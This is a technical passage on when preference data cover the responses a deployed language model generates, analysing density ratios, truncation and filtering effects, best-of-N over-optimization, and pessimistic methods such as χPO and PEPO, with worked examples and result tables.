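For a given prompt, let P be the inference source and Q the relevant training distribution (π_data or p0, depending on the method). Support inclusion means that P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q (P ≪ Q), that is, any set of responses with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. For text, it is enough to check individual responses, but the definition needs sets for images and embeddings because every single point has probability zero.

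When P ≪ Q, the density ratio ρ(y) = P(y) / Q(y) exists, and weighting each training response by ρ turns an average over the training distribution into one over the inference source. How well this works depends on how large ρ gets, which gives four conditions, each implying the ones above it. The examples are the author's own calculations.

| Condition | Formula | Example that meets it but fails the next |
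|---|---|---|
| Support inclusion | P ≪ Q | A response of length n has probability 1/(n(n + 1)) at inference and 2⁻ⁿ in training |
| Finite KL divergence | E_P[log ρ] < ∞ | Preference flow matching in one dimension, with P = π_ref and Q = p0 |
| Finite second moment | E_Q[ρ²] < ∞ | Quality u is uniform between 0 and 1 at inference and has density 1.5√(1 − u) in training |
| Bounded ratio | ρ ≤ C for every response | None, since this is the strongest condition |

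The second moment of the weights equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how much the weights vary. In the flow-matching example, the weights have infinite variance even though the KL divergence is only 0.307 nats.

The ratio is easy to bound when the inference source itself wrote a share λ of the training responses. Q is then at least λP everywhere, so ρ never exceeds 1/λ, however long the responses are. For a model that wrote one in 17 of the responses, the ratio would be at most 17 (author's own arithmetic). This bound requires the model to have used the same instructions and decoding settings as at inference. UltraFeedback doesn't meet that requirement because its system prompts contain randomly chosen principles.

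Deployed language models have a length limit, so the number of possible responses is finite and inclusion alone implies the other three conditions. Only the size of the ratio is then uncertain. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that even with a finite KL divergence, the largest ratio can reach about exp(KL / P(y)). With a divergence of half a nat, a response that makes up 1% of the inference source could be 5 × 10²¹ times rarer in training (this report's arithmetic).

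### Three ways for overlap to fail

Researchers in chemistry, climate science and robotics also have to compare one random process with samples from another. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, survey these fields and sort the failures into three levels:

- **Non-coverage (L1):** the inference source can generate something that has probability zero in training.
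- **Thin overlap (L2):** inclusion holds but the ratio is unbounded. The survey separates the milder case, where the second moment is finite, from the worse one.
- **Singularity (L3):** the two distributions have no overlap at all, or lie on different lower-dimensional sets, so no density ratio exists.

The level of overlap determines what more data can achieve. Under thin overlap, an estimate still converges, though perhaps slowly. Under non-coverage, it may not converge to the right value, and without further assumptions one can only give bounds. Chen and colleagues warn against treating non-coverage as high variance, because capping the largest weights stabilizes the estimate without supplying the missing coverage. Treating thin overlap as non-coverage discards usable data and gives wider bounds than necessary.

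The survey also claims that a gap at a single step makes the two distributions mutually singular, meaning that some set of responses has probability one under P and zero under Q. The proof shows only that P ≪ Q fails, since it finds a set with positive probability under P and zero under Q. Suppose a model calls a search tool in 10% of its responses, the training data contain no tool calls, and the two distributions otherwise agree. Then P ≪ Q fails, but the distributions still share 90% of their probability.

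The weaker claim is still useful, because a single token that is impossible in training puts the whole response outside the training support, and longer responses are more likely to include one. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being impossible in training, 39% of 500-token responses contain at least one (author's arithmetic). The distributions approach singularity only as the length grows without limit.

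Software may not report missing support as an error. In work on simulated robots, *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) sets the ratio to zero wherever the data have probability zero, deliberately keeping its method within the data. With the tool calls above, exact weights would average 0.9 over the training responses instead of 1 (author's own arithmetic). The low average would reveal the missing support, but many implementations rescale the weights to average 1, which hides it.

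### Which inclusion each method needs

The direction of the inclusion depends on the method, and some methods need both directions. In the table, supp(π) is the support of π.

| Method | Inclusion needed | Consequence if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with best-of-N | supp(inference source) ⊆ supp(π_data) | The reward model scores responses that could not have been in its training data |
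| Reward model with reinforcement learning | supp(π_ref) ⊆ supp(π_data) | The same, during optimization |
| DPO, for the loss to be defined | supp(π_data) ⊆ supp(π_ref) | The loss contains a division by zero |
| DPO, for the loss to determine the whole policy | supp(π_ref) ⊆ supp(π_data) | The loss does not fix the probabilities of unlabelled responses |
| IPO | Both of the DPO conditions, so the supports are equal | Either of the DPO failures |
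| Preference flow matching | supp(π_ref) ⊆ supp(p0) | The flow receives starting points on which it could not have trained |
| Reweighting the existing pairs | supp(inference source) ⊆ supp(π_data) | No choice of weights recovers the missing responses |

For reinforcement learning, it is enough to check π_ref, because a policy that generates anything outside the support of π_ref incurs an infinite KL penalty. DPO lacks this protection. Song and colleagues and *Beyond RLHF* both note that it can give positive probability to responses that the reference policy would never generate. With a real language model, such responses are very unlikely under π_ref rather than impossible, since DPO computes π_ref from the model's full output distribution, whatever the decoding settings.

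*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) proposes identity preference optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO. IPO keeps DPO's log-ratios and uses a squared error to pull the difference between those of the preferred and rejected responses towards a fixed, finite target. Its support condition follows from that loss. The support of π_data must lie within that of π_ref, because a labelled response with zero probability under π_ref makes a log-ratio undefined. If π_ref can generate a response that π_data cannot, that response never enters the loss, so many different policies fit equally well unless the support of π_ref also lies within that of π_data.

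Equal supports are not quite enough, because the comparisons must also connect all the responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that a quadratic preference objective has a single best solution if the sampling distribution has full support and the comparisons are connected in this way. Independent draws from one distribution meet the second condition automatically, because any two responses could form a pair. But if a developer pairs short answers only with short ones and long answers only with long ones, the data doesn't determine how likely long answers should be relative to short ones, even if every response appears in it.

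Analyses of DPO often assume that the support condition holds. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) assume that every policy gives positive probability to every token sequence and that the preference dataset is large enough to cover the whole response space. The assumption about policies is realistic for untruncated models, but the one about the dataset cannot literally hold, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token responses (this report's calculation). Their results therefore depend on the model generalizing correctly from the labelled responses to all the others.

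Song and colleagues require bounded ratios rather than inclusion alone. For DPO and IPO they need one bound that covers every policy, while for online reinforcement learning the bound only has to cover policies within some KL distance of π_ref. Taken literally, "every policy" includes those that always give the same response, so the bound must be at least as large as the number of possible responses. For 500 tokens from the same vocabulary, that is about 10²³⁴⁹ (author's own arithmetic). Any untruncated model satisfies the condition, but a bound that large is useless, so the condition is informative only for a restricted class of policies.

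Restricting what the model can learn can also make support inclusion unnecessary, though one must then assume the restriction is valid. *Beyond RLHF* uses a generalized coverage coefficient, which bounds the squared reward error under the target policy by a multiple of the squared error under π_data. This coefficient can be finite even when the largest density ratio is infinite. For example, if reward errors depend on a single feature of a response, and that feature varies in the training data, the data also constrain the error on entirely new responses.

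### What a softmax guarantees, and what breaks it

A language model turns its scores for the next token into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. Exponentials of finite numbers are positive, so every token has a positive probability. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that an unmasked softmax therefore gives positive probability to every finite response that the generation rules permit. π_data has full nominal support if at least one model that contributed to the dataset sampled without truncation and could use every token and length available at inference.

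Truncation is the most common way to lose this guarantee. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose a model generated the labelled responses with truncation that removed 1% of the probability at each step. If the same model now samples without truncation, about 99.3% of its 500-token responses will contain at least one token that could not have appeared at that position in the training data (author's calculation).

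Truncating only at inference keeps the inference samples within the support of the preference data, but it can still make the ratio between their probabilities at inference and in the data large. If truncation removes 1% of the probability at each step, every 500-token response that remains possible becomes about 152 times as likely as it was in the data (author's own arithmetic).

Identical truncation settings don't guarantee inclusion either, because temperature changes which tokens top-p keeps. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.95 keeps all three. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and top-p keeps only the first two if the software applies temperature before truncation. Data collected at temperature 0.5 would then never contain the third token, even though it appears 10% of the time at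 temperature 1. Top-k doesn't have this problem, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is the extreme case. A single model would give the same answer twice, so it would yield no preference pair. If two models decode greedily, π_data contains at most two responses for each prompt.

Filtering can break inclusion even when the sampling was untruncated. A developer may discard refusals, very long answers or pairs with similar scores. Any kind of response that the filter always removes has probability zero in the preference data, however often the model generates it. Sometimes the generators could not have produced a response because they had no access to a tool, lacked a special token that marks a tool call, or stopped at 512 tokens where the deployed model continues to 2,000.

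Deterministic labels, where one response always beats another, matter mainly for methods that start from p0. Disagreement among annotators helps preference flow matching satisfy the support condition, because with noisy labels even an excellent response sometimes loses and so stays among the rejected ones. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if all scores lie between −1 and 1, no response can have a win rate above 88%, so π_ref is never more than 4.2 times p0. With scores between −3 and 3, the limit on π_ref/p0 rises to about 202, and with deterministic labels there is no limit (author's own arithmetic).

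Deterministic labels cause a different problem for DPO. Song and colleagues observe that, under the Bradley-Terry model, such labels can only come from an unbounded reward. DPO's loss then keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards grows, and its ideal solution gives the rejected response probability zero. If a developer uses the resulting model to generate data for another round, the new data will have narrower support than the original model's samples.

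### Why full support says little

Small differences between tokens multiply over a response. Chen and colleagues show that if the ratios for successive tokens are independent and identically distributed under Q, the second moment for a response of T tokens is

E_Q[ρ²] = (1 + χ²)^T

where χ² is the divergence for one token. The examples in this subsection are the author's own arithmetic. Suppose that each token is a choice between two options, and that the more common option has probability 90% in training and 93% at inference. This gives χ² = 0.03²/0.9 + 0.03²/0.1 = 0.01. Over 500 tokens the second moment is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145, so 10,000 weighted training responses carry roughly as much information as 69 fresh samples. At 1,000 tokens the second moment is about 21,000, and the same 10,000 responses are worth less than one fresh sample.

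Tokens in real text are not independent, and many are almost certain under both distributions, so actual ratios may grow more slowly than the formula predicts. Chen and colleagues report that growth remains exponential for many processes with limited memory, but a language model's next token can depend on everything the model has written so far. The formula is therefore unsuitable as an estimate for a particular dataset.

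If a reward depends only on a response's correctness and length, the relevant ratio is between the joint distributions of correctness and length in the preference data and in the reference-model samples. Its second moment cannot exceed that of the ratio for the full text and may be far smaller. A huge ratio for whole responses therefore rules out naive reweighting, but it doesn't show that a reward model will fail.

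Rare kinds of response are a problem even when the training and inference distributions are identical, so that the support condition holds and every density ratio is 1. If a kind of response does not appear in n independent samples, an exact 95% upper bound on its probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.3% for 1,000 samples. If a kind of response with that probability were absent from 1,000 labelled responses, it would still appear in 95% of best-of-1,000 batches, and the reward model would have to score it without any labelled examples.

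### Replacing zero with a threshold

In recent work, researchers therefore ask whether a response is likely enough to turn up in practice. Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or just makes them better at finding answers they could already give.

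*SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) defines a model's empirical support for a problem as the set of correct responses with probability above a threshold ε. This definition is hard to apply to long text. Wu and colleagues measured average entropies of 0.33 to 0.44 per token in three reasoning models. At 0.4 nats per token, a typical 500-token response has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷ (my calculation), far below any threshold one could test by sampling.

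Wu and colleagues avoid this by adding up the probabilities of all correct responses to a question. They call a question accessible if the total exceeds ε, and estimate accessibility in three steps:

1. Fix the decoding settings, including temperature and truncation.
2. Sample n responses to the question and check each one.
3. Count the question as part of the empirical support if at least one response is correct.

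If the model answers a question correctly with probability s, at least one of n sampled answers is correct, and the question passes, with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. There is therefore no sharp cutoff in s, and a question can fail even when s is above zero. After 8,192 answers that are all wrong, the 95% upper bound on s is still about 0.037%.

The number of attempts per question, n, can change which model appears to have the broader support. On a task about counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% of questions with one attempt each, and the base model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 40% and the trained model only 30%, though both models kept the same nominal support throughout.

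Two runs of the same model would also disagree on some borderline questions, so a single gain or loss is weak evidence. But this noise should produce about as many gains as losses. One trained model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, lost 175 questions that its base model had solved and gained only 48, a difference far too large to be noise.

It's less clear whether training can bring rare responses above the threshold. Lee and colleagues state a theorem, which they credit to Wu and colleagues, that under standard training with a KL penalty the trained model's empirical support stays within the reference model's. But the derivation in *The Invisible Leash* suggests otherwise. The exact solution multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, which is at least 1. If correct answers rise from 10% to 50% of the total, each becomes five times as likely, so one that was at half the threshold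 rises to 2.5 times the threshold (author's own arithmetic).

The theorem assumes training from a limited number of samples, where a response that is never sampled cannot earn a reward, while the derivation assumes a perfect optimum. The 48 newly solved questions, though few, show that the theorem is too strong as a description of practice. In preference alignment, a response too rare to matter under π_ref may therefore become common later, so checking the support condition on the starting model does not show whether it holds for the aligned model.

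Another approach looks at individual tokens. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) tracks the average log-probability of the most likely token, the second most likely and so on during training. Under GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the sampled token was increasingly often the most likely one, and the gap between the most likely token and lower-ranked ones widened. This method can show overlap shrinking before whole kinds of response disappear, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

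Someone with preference data can adapt the question-level method by replacing correctness with a property that matters for the application, such as making a tool call, refusing, or running past 500 tokens. If a property is common in fresh samples but missing from the labelled data, there is a practical gap in support, even though the softmax gives every response nonzero probability.

### A check from the documentation alone

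The following check uses only the data card (the document that describes how a dataset was made) and the decoding configuration of the system in use. If the data card lacks the information needed to answer a question, the result is "unknown" rather than "pass".

1. **Training distribution.** Use π_data for a reward model, DPO, IPO or reweighting, and p0 for a map that starts from rejected responses. For DPO and IPO, also check that π_ref can generate every labelled response.
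2. **Generators.** Look for at least one that sampled without truncation. If there is one, truncation has not broken inclusion, and step 3 is unnecessary.
3. **Truncation.** If all the generators truncated, inclusion is safe only if one of them is the model used at inference, with the same instructions, and inference is at least as restrictive. For top-k this means an equal or smaller k. For top-p it means an equal or smaller p and an equal or lower temperature. Top-k on one side and top-p on the other does not pass, and neither does greedy data with sampling at inference.
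4. **Length and format.** Compare the maximum lengths, vocabularies, special tokens and available tools. Inclusion fails if the deployed system can generate something that every generator's rules excluded.
5. **Prompts.** Compare the system prompts, languages and tasks. Support inclusion is a condition on responses to a given prompt, so it offers no protection on a kind of prompt that the data lack.
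6. **Filters.** List every rule that removed responses or pairs, and ask whether it always removes some kind of response that the deployed system can give. For methods that start from p0, removing duplicate answers is enough to cause a failure if the labels are deterministic.
7. **Pairing.** For DPO and IPO, check that the pairing rule does not divide the responses into groups that are never compared with each other.
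8. **Share of own responses.** If the inference source wrote a known share λ of the responses under the same prompts and settings, and nobody filtered them, record 1/λ as an upper limit on the density ratio between the inference source and π_data. This limit does not carry over to p0. Without such a share, the documents give no useful limit, even if every other step passes.

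## Working out what poor coverage can cost

Poor coverage lowers quality when the reward model is inaccurate on responses that are more common at inference than in the preference data, and the alignment method then selects for those errors. Two inequalities limit how much quality can be lost this way.

### From a density ratio to a loss

Write r* for the true reward of a response, r̂ for the reward model's estimate of it, and M for the largest value of π_ref/π_data. Rewriting an average over π_ref as a weighted average over π_data gives:

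E_ref[(r̂ − r*)²] = E_data[(π_ref / π_data) · (r̂ − r*)²] ≤ M · E_data[(r̂ − r*)²]

So the mean squared error on fresh reference samples is at most M times the error on the labelled distribution. (Preference pairs fix the scores only up to a constant for each prompt. The constant never changes which response scores higher, so we can remove it before measuring the error.)

Selecting for high scores then moves the output away from π_ref, towards some policy π. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average error there:

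E_π|r̂ − r*| ≤ √(C(π) · E_ref[(r̂ − r*)²]), where C(π) = E_π[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The coverage coefficient C(π) equals 1 when π is π_ref, and it grows as π concentrates on responses that π_ref seldom gives. Suppose a share p of π_ref's responses are good. A policy that gives only those responses, in their original proportions, has a coverage coefficient of 1/p. If that coefficient is 16, one in 16 of π_ref's responses is good.

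Suppose a reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.05 under π_data, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose also that M is 4, the most it could be if π_ref had written a quarter of the labelled responses, and that the better policy has a coverage coefficient of 16. The squared error is 0.0025 under π_data and at most 0.01 under π_ref, and √(16 × 0.01) = 0.4. An error of 5% of the scale could therefore lead to a loss of about 40% of the scale, before constants. If π_data and π_ref were identical, the loss figure would be 20% (author's arithmetic).

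Suppose a reward model scores everything correctly except fluent answers that never address the question. These deserve 0, but the model scores them 1, slightly above the good answers. If such answers make up 0.25% of the data and 1% of π_ref's samples, the root-mean-square error is 0.05 on the data and 0.1 on the samples, as above. Suppose also that 6.25% of π_ref's answers are good and the rest are worthless.

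### Best-of-N and the cost of a large N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study methods that choose among samples from π_ref with an imperfect reward model. They start from the error under π_ref, so their results concern only the second inequality. They prove that for any such method and any coverage coefficient C from 16 up to the largest possible, some combination of true reward and reward model makes the method lose at least ¼√(C · ε²) against a policy whose coefficient is at most C, where ε is the root-mean-square error under π_ref. In the case above, that is 0.1. The bound holds because the method has access only to r̂. If two true rewards are both close enough to r̂, the method must behave the same way under both and may do badly under one.

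For best-of-N, the number of samples does two jobs. More samples make it likelier that the batch contains a good response, but they also make it likelier that the batch contains an overrated one. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it was under π_ref, so its coverage coefficient is at most N. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough N, Huang and colleagues bound the loss by

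C · log(1/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

up to a constant factor. The fraction shrinks as N grows, while the square root keeps growing. The table shows the same conflict in the example with the fluent but empty answers (author's own arithmetic).

| N | Batch contains a good answer | Batch contains an overrated answer | Best-of-N returns a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1% | 6% |
| 4 | 23% | 4% | 22% |
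| 16 | 64% | 15% | 55% |
| 32 | 87% | 28% | 64% |
| 64 | 98% | 47% | 52% |
| 256 | Nearly 100% | 92% | 8% |

Beyond about N = 31, the score of the chosen answer keeps rising while its true quality falls, which researchers call reward over-optimization or reward hacking. If the empty answers had been as rare under π_ref as in the data, best-of-N would have peaked at 85%, with N around 50. The difference in frequency therefore lowers the result by about 21 points even if the developer retunes N, and by 27 points if N stays around 50 (author's own arithmetic).

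With the best choice of N, the upper bound for best-of-N shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the lower bound for methods in general shrinks in proportion to ε. Dividing the reward model's error by eight therefore divides the best-of-N bound by only four, ignoring logarithms. Huang and colleagues prove that this slower rate can't be improved for best-of-N in general, because for every N there is a problem on which it does that badly even though π_ref covers the better policy well.

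Best-of-N does better under uniform coverage, which bounds the largest ratio π/π_ref for the better policy π instead of the average ratio. A well-chosen N then nearly reaches the lower limit. The example above has uniform coverage, because every good answer is exactly 16 times as likely under the better policy as under the reference model. Best-of-N still collapses there when N is too large, and a developer who cannot check true quality doesn't know which N is best.

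### A pessimistic way to select

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the two jobs of N. It aims at the distribution

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max(0, (r̂(x, y) − λ) / β)

where β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N responses from π_ref, score them, and find the λ for which the average weight is 1.
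2. Draw further responses and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted, or one more fresh sample if N attempts all fail.

For rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than about 1/β times as likely as it was under π_ref, however large N is. Extra samples only bring the output closer to the target distribution.

In the example, the good and the overrated answers have almost the same score, so they get almost the same weight. The algorithm returns a good answer 6.25/7.25 of the time, or 86%, and a larger N doesn't reduce this (author's own arithmetic). Best-of-N never exceeds 64%, because at large N it chooses between answers based on a score difference far smaller than the reward model's error. The algorithm's advantage over best-of-N would shrink if the overrated answers scored well above the good ones.

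The guarantee for this algorithm is √(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β, again up to a constant. With β = ε/√C, all three terms equal √(C · ε²), so the guarantee matches the lower limit up to a constant. Choosing that β requires knowing C and ε, which are unknown in practice.

Huang and colleagues compared the algorithm with best-of-N on school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, for four reward models of increasing size, with best-of-N run at N = 8,192.

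| Task and method | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimistic | 0.87 | 5.61 | 12.03 | 12.44 |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.61 | 4.10 | 12.12 | 13.12 |
| MMLU, pessimistic | −0.71 | 14.29 | 24.48 | 21.12 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.61 | 7.57 | 25.41 | 16.20 |
| MATH, pessimistic | 3.41 | 18.36 | 41.47 | 26.72 |
| MATH, best-of-N | 3.32 | 15.36 | 41.74 | 21.72 |

The margins of error are about one point on GSM8K and four to six on the other tasks, so only the result for OASST on GSM8K is clear. With OASST, the weakest reward model, best-of-N did worse than no selection, while the pessimistic method did about the same as no selection. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because the researchers used its best β but kept N fixed for best-of-N. It shows that a very large N can lower accuracy when the reward model is weak, but not that pessimism beats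 a well-tuned N. Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because each answer is either right or wrong, which favours best-of-N.

### Why DPO needs the data to cover every policy

Changing the model's weights raises the same problem. Let π* be the better policy, π̂ the policy that training produces, and J the average true reward. The loss splits into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π*[r* − r̂] + (E_π*[r̂] − E_π̂[r̂]) + E_π̂[r̂ − r*]

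The part in round brackets is zero or negative if π̂ maximizes the estimated reward. E_π*[r* − r̂] measures how far r̂ underrates the better policy, and the preference data's coverage of that one policy limits this error. E_π̂[r̂ − r*] measures how far r̂ overrates the policy that training produced. This is the dangerous term because π̂ was trained to have a high estimated reward, and producing overrated responses is one way to get it.

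A guarantee for an ordinary method has to allow for every policy that training could produce, because nobody knows in advance which one it will be. It therefore depends on all-policy concentrability, the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in the class. A pessimistic method lowers its estimates where the data are sparse. If it lowers them by enough, the overrating disappears and the guarantee depends only on single-policy concentrability, the coverage coefficient of π*. For learning from a fixed dataset, these coefficients should have π_data in the denominator, but papers that equate π_data with π_ref write π_ref.

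DPO treats its implicit reward as exact, so its guarantees require all-policy concentrability. Its KL penalty discourages large moves, but too weakly. If a policy raises a response's probability from one in a billion to 1%, the KL divergence rises by only about 0.15 nats, which lowers the objective by less than 0.01 reward points at β = 0.05. The coverage coefficient, however, rises to about 100,000, so the upper bound on the average reward error grows by a factor of more than 300 (author's own arithmetic).

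### Chi-squared preference optimization

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which is the coverage coefficient up to a shift and a scale. Its method, χPO, changes one line of DPO by replacing log z with z + log z, where z = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). It also clips extreme differences.

The effect is large at small β. Suppose β is 0.05, response A has the same probability as under π_ref, and response B's fitted reward is one point higher than A's. DPO's formula then makes B's ratio to π_ref about 485 million, so B can dominate even if π_ref almost never produces it. Under χPO the ratio is about 18. Both ratios are this report's own calculations.

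With n preference pairs and the right β, χPO's loss against any policy π* shrinks roughly like √(C(π*)/n). Huang and colleagues also construct a problem on which χPO's loss falls like 1/√n, while DPO's falls like 1/log n whatever β is. Halving the loss on that problem takes four times as many pairs with χPO, but DPO needs the square of the original number. They therefore attribute over-optimization to existing algorithms wasting information that the data contain. The construction supports this for DPO in the worst case, but it gives little indication of how often real datasets resemble that case.

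The proof assumes that π_ref generated both responses in every pair, so a large ratio π/π_ref is a sign that the data contain few responses of the kind π favours. If the data came from elsewhere, but π_ref never gives a response more than M times the probability that π_data gives it, the first inequality above suggests that the guarantee still holds with an extra factor of √M. This extension is this report's, not a theorem in the paper. When M is huge, closeness to π_ref is no evidence that the data contain the kind of responses π favours.

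The researchers compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a summarization dataset. The table shows win rates in percent, with standard errors over three seeds.

| Method and β | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| χPO, β = 0.05 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 48.0 ± 1.6 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| χPO, β = 0.005 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |
| DPO, β = 0.005 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

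At the usual setting for DPO, β = 0.05 and one epoch, the results of DPO and χPO are indistinguishable. χPO does better when training goes on too long or the penalty is too weak. It is therefore useful as protection against overtraining when a developer cannot tell when to stop, but it did not raise the best result much.

### When nobody knows the data distribution

χPO measures how far a policy strays from π_ref, so it needs π_ref to resemble the data. Barla and colleagues designed PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization) for datasets such as UltraFeedback, where π_data is unknown and may look nothing like π_ref. It gets its caution from disagreement between models instead of from a known distribution:

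1. Split the preference pairs into L separate subsets.
2. Train one DPO-style model on each subset. The models share a frozen base and differ only in small add-on weights (low-rank adapters).
3. When generating, give each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of the L models assigns to it, after a correction that puts the models on a common scale.

Models trained on separate data should give similar probabilities to responses the dataset covers well and different probabilities to the others, where chance determines the result. Suppose two models give responses A, B and C the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). Averaging them makes B the least likely, at 30%. Taking the minimum for each response gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.1), which rescales to 20%, 60% and 20%, so B becomes the most likely because both models give it 30% (author's own arithmetic, leaving out the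 correction).

In principle, one can sample from this distribution simply by drawing a response from one of the models and accepting it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that model's probability. In the example, half of the draws are accepted. With real models, the acceptance rate fell towards zero as training went on, and generating and judging answers for the AlpacaEval2 benchmark took about 80 hours on an A100 processor. Barla and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments with an approximation that takes the minimum at every token, which took 1.25 hours.

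A test with three actions and no prompt shows why π_ref can be the wrong distribution to measure coverage against. The last two columns give the coverage coefficient of a policy that always picks the given action, which is 1 divided by the action's probability (author's own arithmetic).

| Action | Average reward | π_data | π_ref | Coefficient under π_data | Coefficient under π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
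| 1 | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.00025 | 25 | 4,000 |
| 2 (best) | 1.5 | 0.93 | 0.00025 | 1.08 | 4,000 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.9995 | 33 | 1.00 |

The data cover the best action almost perfectly, but by χPO's measure that action looks about 4,000 times less certain than action 3. At the experiment's β of 0.001, χPO's solution would choose the best action only about 12% of the time even with the exact average rewards, because the penalty for leaving π_ref outweighs the half point of reward (author's own arithmetic). A β eight times smaller would remove this obstacle, so the failure depends on the choice of β. But a smaller β also weakens the protection that χPO is designed to provide.

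DPO fails here because of poor data on the bad actions. In a dataset of 90 pairs, only about five compare actions 2 and 3. With these average rewards, action 3 would win at least three of the five about 28% of the time (author's own arithmetic). At such a small β, DPO would then put almost all its probability on action 3. PEPO found the best action once the dataset was large enough. When Barla and colleagues set π_ref equal to π_data instead, both PEPO and χPO beat DPO.

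PEPO's guarantee depends on the coverage coefficient of π* under π_data, and the method can be run without knowing that coefficient. But the proof is tabular, meaning that it treats every prompt and response as a separate table entry, so data on one gives no information about another. The bound on the loss grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, which makes it too loose to be useful for text. The theory also requires a large ensemble. In a second test with 20 possible answers, it requires 32 models for 95% confidence (author's own arithmetic), whereas three worked best in the experiment. For 500-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would require about 38,000 models (author's own arithmetic).

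The language-model experiments used UltraFeedback and ensembles with two to four members. DPO's win rate rose over the first few epochs and then fell, while PEPO's levelled off once the ensemble was large enough. The table gives win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval2, with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge and each method at its best epoch.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
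|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

Barla and colleagues report that PEPO also improved on DPO for Zephyr-7B and performed convincingly for Yi-34B. Its lead over χPO is about 2.5 standard errors on each of the two models in the table (calculated for this report), but every run used the same random seed, so the standard errors don't include variation between training runs.

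The results are consistent with the theory but don't confirm its explanation, because combining several models might help even if π_ref had generated all the data. No language-model experiment tested this. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights, so it suits the last stage of training, not an intermediate one.

### Learning the reward from scratch

The best-of-N theory takes the reward model and its error as given. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask when a learner can succeed if it must also learn the reward from labelled responses. In their setting, every response is either good or bad, and π_ref gives a good one with probability at least γ. Training and test responses both come from π_ref, so there is no distribution shift between them.

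They prove that learning is possible exactly when a quantity they call the alignment dimension is finite. This is the largest number of response pairs such that, for every way of picking one winner from each pair, some possible reward function rates the winners good and the losers bad. If there is no largest number, past comparisons may provide no information about new ones.

Their examples show that common recipes can fail even without a gap. In one, each prompt has numbered answers, and the answers up to some unknown cutoff are good. For a new prompt, π_ref gives the answers just below and just above the cutoff equally often. A learned reward that only labels answers "good" or "bad" amounts to a guess at the cutoff and is wrong at least half of the time on average, even though picking the lower-numbered answer always works. The example doesn't show that ordinary reward models would fail,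 because they give graded scores, and a score that falls as the number rises would solve the problem. Hanneke and colleagues acknowledge that the example leaves graded rewards open.

Pessimism fails in another example, which has two possible answers. The first is good on every prompt except one unknown prompt, where only the second is good. On a prompt outside the training data, each answer is bad under at least one reward function consistent with the data. A pessimistic rule that judges answers by their worst case therefore can't choose between them, whereas always picking the first answer would fail on at most one prompt. The pessimistic rule here is stricter than the one InferenceTimePessimism uses, so the two results don't conflict.

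Their own method learns to compare two responses, runs a tournament among k samples and returns one with the most wins. If every comparison between a good and a bad response is correct, a good response wins, because it beats all the bad ones, while a bad response can beat only the other bad ones. With γ = 1/16 and a 5% failure rate, k has to be 60, and the number of training prompts has to be of order k²/0.05 = 72,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors (author's own arithmetic).

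The theorem doesn't cover data from another source, but the first inequality extends to pairs. If any single response is at most M times as likely under π_ref as under π_data, then any pair of independent responses is at most M² times as likely. With M = 4, a comparator's error rate on fresh pairs from π_ref could therefore be up to 16 times its error rate on the labelled pairs (author's own arithmetic).

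### Generalization and loose constants

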